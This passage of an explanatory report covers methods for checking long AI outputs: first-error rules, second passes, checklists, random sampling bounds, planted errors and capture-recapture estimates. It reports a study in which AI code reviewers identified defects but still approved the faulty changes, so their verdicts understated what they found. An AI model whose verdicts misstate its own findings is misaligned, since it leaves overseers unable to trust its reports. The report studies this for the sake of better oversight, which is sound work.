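In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones.

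In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article instead of asking them about it. The researchers wrote the article, which was about the film industry and included two misleading claims, three true ones and one that the accompanying data could not settle. Participants were asked to find and check claims using AI tools, tables and charts. They knew the study was about how they worked, not how many verdicts they got right.

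On average, the participants picked out about seven claims and gave a verdict on six. In the 29 cases where the researchers could compare a participant's verdict on a misleading claim with the automatic checker's, the participants were right 15 times and the checker was right 12 times. Seven of the 22 participants did not call anything in the article misleading.

The two participants who checked the fewest claims looked only at the claims the AI had picked out. Each checked four, judged them all true, and gave the highest confidence rating every time.

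These results are consistent with the survey, since a person can honestly say that she checks AI output and still miss half of the errors she looks at. The researchers asked and paid the participants to check, so people at home or at work may check less.

This is one of the few studies that asked people why they stopped. Ten participants treated a chart they had made themselves as decisive, and ten wanted several tools to give the same result. These answers explain why participants stopped working on a single claim, but not why they decided they had checked enough of the article.

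### Missed or never reached?

The experiments differ in what reviewers knew and in whether the main point was right.

| Study | Items with an error | What reviewers knew | Main point | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | No warning mentioned | Wrong in the two missed emergencies | About 33% |
| Dong and colleagues | 34 of 120 scores | The AI could be wrong | Each score judged separately | 44% |
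| Irons and colleagues | 30% of answers | Any answer could be wrong | Each answer judged separately | 41% to 81% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Two-thirds of answers | Any answer could be wrong | Wrong | 39% to 65% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 2 of 6 tasks | Passing the tests was no guarantee | Code passed the basic tests | 39% |

Warned reviewers didn't always have a high hit rate, but we can't tell how much warnings help by comparing the rows, because the studies differed in their reviewers, errors and definitions of a catch. Differences within a study are more informative, such as the drop from 74% to 41% when people had an AI's explanation instead of the article.

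Reviewers in the studies by Dong et al. and Irons et al. missed between 19% and 59% of the errors, even though they had to give a verdict on every item. They may have looked at too little evidence for each verdict, failed to recognise the errors, or noticed them and let them pass.

Early stopping could still matter when reviewers can move on whenever they choose. Physicians in Biro's study could send a draft after reading its first line, and programmers in Dissanayake's could move on as soon as the tests passed. Without a record of what each person read and looked up, we can't tell how many errors they missed because they stopped early.

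The code that passed its tests comes closest to an AI report with a confirmed conclusion. The programmers had evidence that the main function worked, and then missed 61% of the remaining defects. But no comparison group reviewed the same code without first seeing it pass. Hit rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so many of the defects may have been hard to find in any circumstances.

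Even good measurements from these experiments might not apply to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Errors were also common in the experiments, affecting between 22% and 67% of items. Rates in that range can be realistic, since Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the claims they tested from AI research reports were unsupported, not counting those they had altered themselves. But the cardiology system's estimated error rate was only 3.2%. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer of that system's output could catch a smaller share than these experiments suggest.

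## Instructions that keep raters searching

For some of the best-known collections of AI mistakes, raters followed a first-error rule, which required them to read each output in order, mark the first mistake and move on to the next output. A rater who followed this rule on the hospital's heart-monitor report would be right to stop at claim 9.

### Stopping at the first error on purpose

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge the steps of maths solutions that GPT-4 had written. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For about 95% of the labels, the task ended as soon as the rater marked a step as wrong.

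The researchers had labellers stop at the first mistake for two reasons. First, they wanted a simple comparison between two ways of training a model to grade solutions, one using only whether the whole solution was right and the other using labels on its steps. Under this rule, the step labels added only one fact about a wrong solution, the location of its first mistake. Second, the rule kept the labelling work similar for both methods, because someone who can't easily check the final answer has to read as far as the first mistake just to learn that a solution is wrong.

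The labels served their purpose. The grading model scored each solution by the probability that every step was right, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. When the model chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used the rule for a different reason in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 AI solutions to puzzles and arithmetic problems. A step that follows logically from an earlier mistake may still be false, and it isn't obvious whether a rater should call it an error. Raters don't have to decide this if they skip the steps after the mistake.

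Stopping at the first error saves raters a lot of reading. In *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of school maths solutions, the average solution had 8.3 steps and the first error came at step 3.9 on average. A rater who stopped there would skip about half of a flawed solution.

For a long report, we can work out the saving. If every claim has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out. A rater who never overlooks an error will then read, on average,

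(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

of the n claims. With 40 claims and an error rate of 7.5%, that is 12.7 claims. The rule saves her 68% of the reading, but she also misses 68% of the errors, because the claims she skips are just as likely to be wrong as the ones she reads.

If errors are independent, we can still estimate the average error rate from first-error labels by dividing the errors found by the claims read. This estimate can be wrong when errors cluster. Suppose again that half of an AI's 40-claim reports have 1% of their claims wrong and the other half have 10%. The true average is 5.5%, but this method would give about 3.1%, because raters would read 33 claims on average in the good reports and only ten in the bad ones.

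The labels also can't show how serious the remaining errors are. In the heart-monitor report, a rater would record that a threshold is off by five beats but never see that claim 24 puts a recommendation in the wrong class.

### What raters do after the first error now

Researchers still use the stop-at-first-error rule when they need only one error. *AndroidFlux* (2026) looks for the first wrong action in an AI agent's use of a phone and uses it as the starting point for experiments on recovering from failure. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels the first unjustified step in a mathematical proof, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, an older benchmark, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. A rater using LeanPRM's stricter definition could stop at a harmless gap and never reach the real mistake.

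Other datasets have a verdict on every step, but their makers have to decide how to label steps that build on a mistake. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats every step after a wrong one as wrong, though it acknowledges that a later step need not depend on all the earlier ones. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make later steps wrong.

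These choices can produce very different counts. Suppose a solution has ten steps. Step 4 is wrong, steps 5 to 7 build on it, and step 9 contains a separate mistake.

| Rule | Steps that count as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 4 | 1 |
| Everything after an error is wrong | 4 to 10 | 7 |
| Mistakes and whatever derives from them | 4 to 7, and 9 | 5 |
| Only steps with a mistake of their own | 4 and 9 | 2 |

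The last rule suits an AI report best, because most of the report's claims don't depend on each other and the total is the number of things someone has to fix. Raters can note which other claims depend on each mistake.

Some instructions for rating translations cap the number of errors a rater marks in each segment of text. A rater asked for the five worst errors must still read the whole segment to identify them. If she may report the first five she notices, the cap ends her search as a first-error rule would, only later. In both cases, a segment with nine errors gets the same count as one with five.

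*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) calls Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) the current state of the art. In MQM, professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity. A translation's score is a weighted sum of these errors, so if raters stopped at the first error, a terrible translation could score about the same as one with a single slip.

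### Judging the steps before the conclusion

Reviewers who know that a conclusion is right may be too lenient with the steps behind it. An obvious remedy is to assess the two separately, as Zeng and colleagues did for their maths dataset. They automatically marked a solution as incorrect if its final answer was wrong. If the answer was right, raters had to review the whole chain of reasoning before passing the solution. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether raters found more errors this way.

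A stronger version hides the conclusion until the reviewer has judged the steps. The evidence for this is indirect. Yeadon and colleagues' AI reviewers withdrew some correct objections once they learned that the answer was right.

Lightman and colleagues showed raters the correct final answer because it can help them resolve their own misunderstandings. But the researchers had deliberately chosen convincing wrong solutions, and in the main phase only 13.2% of the solutions reached the right answer. A rater who knew the answer could therefore usually tell that the solution contained a mistake. With an AI system that is usually right, the same information would mostly reassure raters.

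The hospital's reviewer could write down her verdicts on the other claims before she checks the conclusion. If the conclusion then makes her doubt an objection, she can withdraw it, but the record will show that she did. She'll probably guess the conclusion from the other claims anyway, so the benefit may come more from the order than from keeping the conclusion from her.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that radiologists survey the whole mammogram before concentrating on the main abnormality, and deliberately search again afterwards. The paper does not test either habit.

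### A verdict on every claim

If the form requires a verdict on all 40 claims, the reviewer can't stop at claim 21. But she can still tick a box without looking anything up, or misjudge the claim, as Huang and colleagues' specialists often did.

Pandit and colleagues asked 29 AI models for a verdict on each step of solutions to olympiad problems, and the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. Judging from its scores, GPT-4.1, an older model, passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

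More verdicts can also mean more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues had AI models from 2023 look for the first mistake in a solution, either by judging the whole solution at once or by judging each step separately. Judging each step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39.8% to 52.9%, but most of the solutions contained a mistake, and the models became worse at recognising the correct ones. The researchers suspected that each extra verdict was another chance to raise a false alarm. A human reviewer with a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim would flag at least one of the heart-monitor report's 37 correct claims 53% of the time.

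How long checking takes depends heavily on the material. Pandit and colleagues' annotators and reviewers spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps of olympiad proofs, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, a 40-claim report would take almost 11 hours, but comparing a date or a heart rate with its source takes far less time than checking a proof step.

Asking the reviewer to paste the relevant source passage next to each verdict would make it harder to skip the lookup. It would also let a colleague check whether the reviewer had opened the right document.

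### Looking again

The clearest evidence that people miss errors on a first reading and can find many of them on a second comes from translation. Riley and colleagues had 18 professional translators mark errors in Chinese-to-English or English-to-German machine translations of news articles. The translators then went over the marked texts again and could delete, change or add marks. Some reviewed their own marks and others reviewed a colleague's, without being told whose they were.

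| Who did the second pass | Earlier marks deleted | New marks per 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 30–41 |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 55–59 |

Judging by what the same translators had marked after two passes, their first pass had found only about 69% to 75% of the errors.

Two separate groups of translators agreed more closely after a second pass, which suggests that many of the new marks identified real errors, though some may have been merely fussy. Their rate of agreement on how two translations compared rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese and from 57% to 66% for German.

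A colleague adds more than the original rater but also deletes more, so part of the difference may be that she has different standards. The experiment also didn't compare a second pass with a longer first one, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time.

Reviewers who see earlier marks may leave false ones in place. When Riley and colleagues added false marks to correct text, the typical translator left 9% of them unchanged for Chinese and 14% for German, and one translator left 79%. Hiding the first reviewer's findings from the second avoids this problem, and comparing their independent lists also helps estimate how many errors both missed.

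Starting with marks from an AI system didn't seem to make the translators stop early. The AI systems had marked only about 37% as many errors as people did, but the translators added 1.7 to 2 new marks for each one they were given, so they ended up with roughly as many marks as they would have made from scratch. Unlike Tufano and colleagues' programmers, translators have to read the whole text, which may be why the AI's marks narrowed their search less.

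Money might also keep people looking. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a project that paid students $5 for each item they checked. If a second student caught a mistake, the first lost $3 and the second gained $3. The share of labels that students identified as wrong fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. The students may have improved with practice, though, and without a group on flat pay we can't tell how much the bonus and penalty helped.

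### Removing errors already found

Removing the first target helped people in letter searches, so Adamo and colleagues suggest testing whether it also helps to block out each abnormality in a medical image once a radiologist has marked it.

The equivalent for text would be to correct each error in a working copy and continue from there. This would stop a reviewer from returning to the same wrong number and give a second reader a cleaner text. But a second reader who doesn't know that the report had a wrong threshold may trust the other numbers too much, so the reviewer should keep the corrections in a separate log that she sees after her own check. No experiment has shown that any of this helps with text.

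### Checklists

Adamo and colleagues write in their review that checklists "did affect" the rate of these misses, which looks like a mistake for "did not". The results of the original experiments are more complicated.

The idea arose by accident. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 readers described aloud what they were looking at while they searched chest X-rays. Adding a nodule no longer reduced their overall accuracy at detecting other abnormalities, although a smaller effect remained in another analysis. The researchers thought the readers might have made up informal checklists to help them talk through the search.

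So they tried a formal checklist in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006). The nodule again made no difference to the 20 readers' accuracy, but the area under their ROC curve averaged only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked through the same X-rays. The researchers advised against using a checklist for this purpose and suspected that it interfered with the readers' own way of searching.

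The readers also had to look away from the image to use the list. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) therefore had 20 radiologists work through a checklist aloud. The nodules still made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001).

Checklists look more promising when they list things people might not otherwise check. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, tested 40 students on chest X-rays. On images with several abnormalities, students with a checklist found about half of them, more than students without one.

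The task most like checking an AI report is checking an automatically generated radiotherapy plan. *Development and validation of a checklist* describes two tests in which people looked for errors in such plans. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and then 35 of 40 (88%) with one. They always used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the other test, trainees with a revised checklist found 70% of the errors, and other trainees without one found 53% (p = 0.08).

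A treatment plan has many items that a reviewer can forget to check, whereas a radiologist's eyes usually pass over most of a chest X-ray even without a list. If that is right, a checklist for an AI report should name specific comparisons, such as "Is the recommendation in the same class as in the guideline?", because a reminder to "check for accuracy" would add little.

### Listing what should be there

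None of these instructions helps much with omissions, because a reviewer who checks every claim in a report is checking only what the report includes. The hospital's AI report could have 40 correct claims and still leave out a warning about which patients shouldn't use the monitors.

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested a remedy on AI judges that looked for missing facts in clinical notes. Asking the judges whether a note was complete mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. With one such yes-or-no question, they flagged 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones.

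It helped to list the important facts in the doctor's conversation with the patient, then check whether each one was in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in separate steps, where the model that made the list never saw the note, and also in a single prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that scored notes from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
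| List and check in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The last column suggests that the two list-based methods were about equally good at telling incomplete notes from complete ones, and the single prompt just had a lower threshold for flagging notes as incomplete. The single prompt still missed 63% of the incomplete notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination result was missing from its proper section but remained in the summary.

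The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from asking for a definite verdict on each fact. The list also has to be selective. A cruder method that listed about 62 facts per conversation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note includes everything.

These results are about AI judges. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed omissions about as often as other errors, so people may have less to gain from a list. A list would still give the hospital's reviewer something to look for. She should write it from the guideline before she reads the report, or the report may influence what she thinks is important.

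### Recording findings apart from the verdict

A reviewer can find an error and still approve the work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but the researchers labeled 55 of them wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, which produced 495 reviews of wrong changes.

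The models approved the change in 290 of those reviews. In 111 of these, they had identified the defect that made the change wrong, and in another 64 they had identified part of it. Across all the reviews, including rejections, the models identified the defect in 257 and approved the change in 43% of those 257.

Some of those passes may have been reasonable. The models had instructions to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. AI models also judged which reviews had named the defect, and no person checked their work.

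Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the models had missed the defect in all 290 reviews, and might tell them to search harder. More effort did help Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. But Shen and colleagues point out that part of this gain may have come from taking defects more seriously rather than finding more of them.

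It is therefore better to have reviewers record everything they find, with a severity for each item, and decide separately whether the work is good enough. The committee could then decide whether the five-beat difference in claim 9 mattered. Shen and colleagues did not count how often the models raised concerns about correct changes but still passed them, so we can't tell from their results how many extra false alarms these records would contain.

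### A protocol for the 40-claim report

The table combines these ideas into a procedure for the heart-monitor report. The three minutes for looking up a claim is an assumption, and the other times are rough guesses.

| Step | Minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the guideline, list ten points the report should cover, before reading it | 10 | Tested on AI judges |
| Number the claims and move the conclusion to the end | 5 | Inferred |
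| Check the other 39 claims, with a verdict and a source passage for each | 117 | Verdicts tested on AI models; passages inferred |
| Look for each of the ten points in the report | 5 | Tested on AI judges |
| Check the conclusion, and log any objection withdrawn afterwards | 3 | Inferred |
| Have a colleague compare all 40 claims with the passages, without seeing the verdicts | 40 | Second pass tested with translators; hiding verdicts inferred |
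| Compare the two sets of findings, rate their severity and decide what to fix | 10 | Inferred |
| Total | 190 | |

By comparison, checking the conclusion and then reading as far as claim 9 takes about half an hour and catches one of the three errors.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose 3.2% of claims are wrong, as in the cardiology system's output, and that the first reviewer catches 60% of the errors and her colleague catches half of the rest. Together they catch 80%. A three-minute check of a claim by the first reviewer has a 1.9% chance of catching an error, and a one-minute check by her colleague has a 0.64% chance. Either check saves time overall if catching an error saves more than about 156 minutes, not counting time spent on false alarms.

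The colleague's check is quick only because she relies on passages the first reviewer chose. If the first reviewer pasted the wrong paragraph of the guideline, the claim may still match it, so she should open the guideline herself whenever a passage lacks context.

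## Auditing a long output: sampling and estimating what was missed

Checking every claim in the 40-claim report takes about three hours, so a report five times as long would take two working days. An auditor without that much time has to leave most claims unchecked and estimate how many of them are wrong.

Suppose the hospital's next AI report has 200 claims, in ten sections of 20. The auditor decides to check 60 claims and then stop, whatever she finds. She can choose the number by weighing the effort of checking against the harm from missed errors, but she should choose it before she starts reading.

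If a reviewer uses her results to decide when to stop, they become hard to interpret. A run of correct claims, for example, is much weaker evidence of accuracy if she kept reading until she got one. Suppose 7.5% of the claims are wrong. If she picks 20 claims in advance, there is about a 21% chance that all of them are right. But if she keeps reading until she has seen 20 correct claims in a row, she has an 84% chance of getting such a run within her first 80 claims.

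### Sixty claims and no errors

The auditor numbers the claims, has a computer draw 60 at random, checks each one against its source and finds no errors. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. She wants the largest p that would still give her a clean sample at least 5% of the time, so she solves

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

This is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation, which is 5% here. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

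The formula treats the 60 claims as a sample from an endless supply, but the report has only 200. If nine of them were wrong, the chance that all nine were among the 140 she didn't read would be

(140/200) × (139/199) × … × (132/192) ≈ 3.7%.

With eight wrong claims, the chance that her sample contains none of them is 5.4%. She can therefore rule out nine errors but not eight, so the bound falls to 8 in 200, or 4%. This adjustment matters more when she reads more of the report. To show that no more than two claims were wrong, she would need about 300 clean claims under the simple formula, which is more than the report contains, but 126 under the adjusted one.

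These bounds assume that she recognises every wrong claim she checks, which reviewers of AI work rarely do. If she notices 60% of them, the chance that a random claim is wrong and she notices it is 0.6p. The limit of 4.9% then applies to 0.6p, so p could be as high as 8.1%.

| | She recognises every error | She recognises 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 4.9% wrong | 8.1% wrong |
| Adjusted for 200 claims | 8 claims (4%) | 14 claims (7%) |

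### Which claims to check

These bounds hold even if the errors are all in one place, but only if she draws claims individually instead of saving time by reading whole sections. Suppose ten claims are wrong, all in the same section, perhaps because the AI misread one source. If she reads three of the ten sections, she has a 70% chance of missing all ten errors. That chance falls to 2.6% if she draws 60 claims from the whole report, and to 0.5% if she draws six from each section.

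Pooling audits of several reports can cause the same problem. In Lijo's experiment, the AI model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which would put its error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs were not independent tests, as Lijo acknowledges, because they covered only 20 sets of company filings. Ignoring this kind of grouping makes results look more certain than they are. In one of Lijo's simulations, with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, 95% confidence intervals that ignored which worker did which task contained the true value only 88% of the time.

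Random sampling is a poor way to check claims where a single error could harm a patient. If 20 of the 200 claims are about doses, thresholds or warnings, a random sample of 60 would leave about 14 of them unread. The auditor should check all 20 and then draw her 60 from the other 180.

She may also want to start with claims that look suspicious. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the errors that remain after this kind of targeted checking. If a share e of all claims is wrong, and she checks a share b of the claims that includes a share R of the errors, the error rate among the unchecked claims is

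e(1 − R) / (1 − b).

Suppose ten of a report's 200 claims are wrong. If a reviewer checks 60 claims at random, they would include about three of the errors, leaving an error rate of about 5% among the rest. If she instead checks 60 claims she finds suspicious, and they include six of the errors, the rate among the rest falls to 2.9%. But she can't estimate the total number of errors from the suspicious claims alone, because applying their 10% error rate to the whole report would give 20 errors instead of ten. She needs a separate random sample for that estimate.

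People who choose which claims to check don't choose at random. The readers in the study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues picked 161 claims to check, 88 of which the AI had suggested. Fifteen readers started with the AI's suggestions, and one of them admitted, "I was lazy, I was reluctant to pick the claims one by one."

### What checking half of a text can show

A random part of a text can give a good idea of its overall quality. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had freelancers judge whether each clause of 120 long summaries was faithful to its source. The researchers then calculated what the scores would have been if each person had judged only a random half of the clauses. The half-checks ranked the summaries in much the same order as the full checks (Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is an identical order), but their scores varied 30% to 40% more from one person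 to another.

Krishna and colleagues warned that partial checking might fail on summaries with very few errors, but the systems of the time made plenty. The warning is more relevant now that systems make fewer. If a 200-claim report has three errors, a random half of the claims has a 12% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample gives an accurate estimate of the number of errors, those in the unchecked half remain uncorrected.

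Checking half the claims may also take more than half the time. In a second test in the same paper, people took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds per clause across the whole summary. Krishna and colleagues think people sped up as they got to know the source. Someone checking 60 scattered claims could be slower because they have less chance to do this, especially if each claim has a different source.

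### Planting errors to measure the hit rate

To estimate her hit rate and correct for it, the auditor can ask a colleague to plant errors in a copy of the report and keep a list of them. Suppose she reads the whole report this time and finds six of the ten planted errors and nine real ones. If she is equally good at finding both kinds, the nine are about 60% of the real errors, so there are about 9/0.6 = 15 in all and she has missed about six.

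The mathematician Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. It is an example of capture–recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Ten planted errors give only a rough hit rate. Finding six of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the report could contain between 10 and 34 real errors. If she found 24 of 40, that range would narrow to between 12 and 21 errors. But 40 planted errors would make mistakes far more common in this report than in her usual work, which could inflate her hit rate. It would be better to plant a few errors in each of many reports, pool the results, and remove the planted errors before anyone uses the reports.

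Airports routinely use planted targets. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-rays of real passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was fake. This gives the airport a running hit rate for each screener. Screeners also see threats more often, which may help them find real ones. The hit rate applies only to the kinds of threat in the software's library, though, and screeners might do worse with unfamiliar ones.

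Audits of text have a similar weakness, because planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 AI models reviewed code for computer chips. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug, which an AI had made while writing the code, and another with a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504.

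The reviewers caught 94.4% of the real bugs and 98.2% of the planted ones. This difference hardly affects the estimated total, but it matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know how many errors remain. The reviewers found 476 real bugs, and dividing by 0.982 gives an estimate of about 485, which implies that they missed only nine when they actually missed 28.

In ordinary software the gap may be larger. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on real and planted bugs and reports that their F1 score fell by 92% on samples with only real bugs. F1 combines the share of bugs found with the share of reported bugs that are genuine, so the drop doesn't come from missed bugs alone. According to the paper, the planted bugs were small and familiar, and each sample had only one.

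The kind of planted error matters too. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that looked up between one and nine figures caught 89% of errors where the draft gave another company's figure, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The hospital's auditor should plant errors like the ones her AI system makes, such as a recommendation one class too high.

She should also count a planted error as found only if she has identified what is wrong. Mahmud checked the reviewers' explanations as well as their verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

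### An audit of 2,500 papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to try this correction on a real audit. GPT-5 checked 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the system caught 60% of them.

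Together these figures imply about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6), roughly 40% more than the system flagged. The true number could be higher if the planted mistakes were easier to find than the real ones. The 83.2% may also not hold for the average paper, because it comes from 60 papers in which the system had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake.

Most of the mistakes were minor. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, meaning they might change a result or mislead a reader. Without this breakdown, an estimate of 6.5 mistakes per paper would sound much worse.

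### Comparing two reviewers' lists

The hospital can also estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by having two people check the report independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, which suggests that she finds about half of the errors in the report. If so, the 10 she found imply a total of about 20. Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

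In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors and have c in common, the estimated total is

ab / c.

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in 1975 (Klazar, 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*). With numbers this small, the true total could easily be as high as 27 by chance alone.

The reviewers need to record which claims they flagged, not just how many, so that an auditor can count the claims both of them flagged. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for cases where this overlap is unknown, but it requires data from several items. With only two totals from a single report, an auditor can't tell whether the report has few errors or the reviewers missed many.

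Someone should also check the flagged claims before applying the formula. False alarms seldom appear on both lists, so they raise a and b but not c. Two false alarms on each list would raise the estimate in the example from 20 to 28.

The formula assumes that errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to find than errors the first caught. This is rarely true. Suppose the report has ten more errors that neither reviewer can recognise, because both are using an outdated guideline. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but the report would have 30 errors, and 14 would remain undetected.

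The estimate can be far too low even when every error is possible to find. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer will find ten errors, and 8.2 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 12.2. Together the reviewers will have found 11.8, so they will seem nearly finished when about eight errors remain.

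Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models look for 150 planted errors in 30 documents and pieces of code. The model that had written the documents and code found 56 errors. A model from another company found 64, and 35 were on both lists. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors. The two models had found 85 between them, so an auditor would have estimated that they missed 17, but they missed 65. The program that matched findings to planted errors may have made mistakes, but an underestimate this large suggests that the two models tended to miss the same errors.

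Using the same model twice would probably give a worse estimate of the missed errors than using two different models. On average, two sessions with the first model shared 52% of the errors they found between them, compared with 46% when the second session used the other company's model. More overlap lowers the estimate, even when the sessions overlap because they tend to miss the same errors.

The formula can also overestimate the total number of errors. If one reviewer is good at spotting wrong numbers and the other at spotting misread recommendations, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate because it leads the hospital to check more than it needs to.

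### How the estimates did in software inspection

Software engineers have tested this method on documents with a known number of defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, used data from experiments at NASA in 1994 and 1995, in which professionals read specifications for systems such as a cash machine and a parking garage. The cash-machine document was 17 pages long and had 29 defects. The defects were mistakes people had made while writing the documents, rather than planted ones.

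The researchers tested six versions of the estimate on every possible combination of inspectors. Some versions allowed for some defects being harder to find, or some inspectors being better at finding them. The estimates were usually too low. With two or three inspectors, no version was accurate enough to rely on. With four or five, the versions that allowed for harder-to-find defects had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

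*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method's estimates were too low. The participants looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in an ordinary text, which is closer to checking an AI report. The estimates improved when the researchers separated easy errors from hard ones and applied a correction based on earlier inspections.

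Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find, but that the field still needed practical experience with it. Few organisations will pay four people to read the same AI report. With two reviewers, the hospital should treat the formula's estimate as a minimum. If the estimate of remaining errors is high, someone should read the report again, but a low estimate is only weak reassurance.

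### Stopping rules from document review

Lawyers and medical researchers often have to find all the relevant documents among thousands. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents by how relevant they are likely to be, and people read from the top of the list until they think they have found nearly all the relevant ones. Recall is the share of relevant documents they have found.

A common rule in screening documents for systematic reviews is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant ones in a row, such as 50 or 200. A reviewer who stops checking an AI report after finding no errors for a while is following an informal version of this rule. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, object that the rule gives no measure of uncertainty and no good way to choose the number. It also doesn't account for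 how many documents are left. If 2% of the unread documents are relevant, stopping misses two when 100 are unread but 200 when 10,000 are.

Another approach is to estimate the number of relevant documents from a random sample at the start, and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen show how unreliable this is with an example in which 500 of 20,000 documents are relevant and the sample has 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate is so low that people stop before reaching 95% recall. In another 29%, it is so high that they never reach their target and read everything.

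In one proposed method, reviewers read from the top of the list for a while and then switch to a random sample of the remaining documents. They stop once the sample makes it unlikely, at a chosen confidence level, that recall is still below the target.

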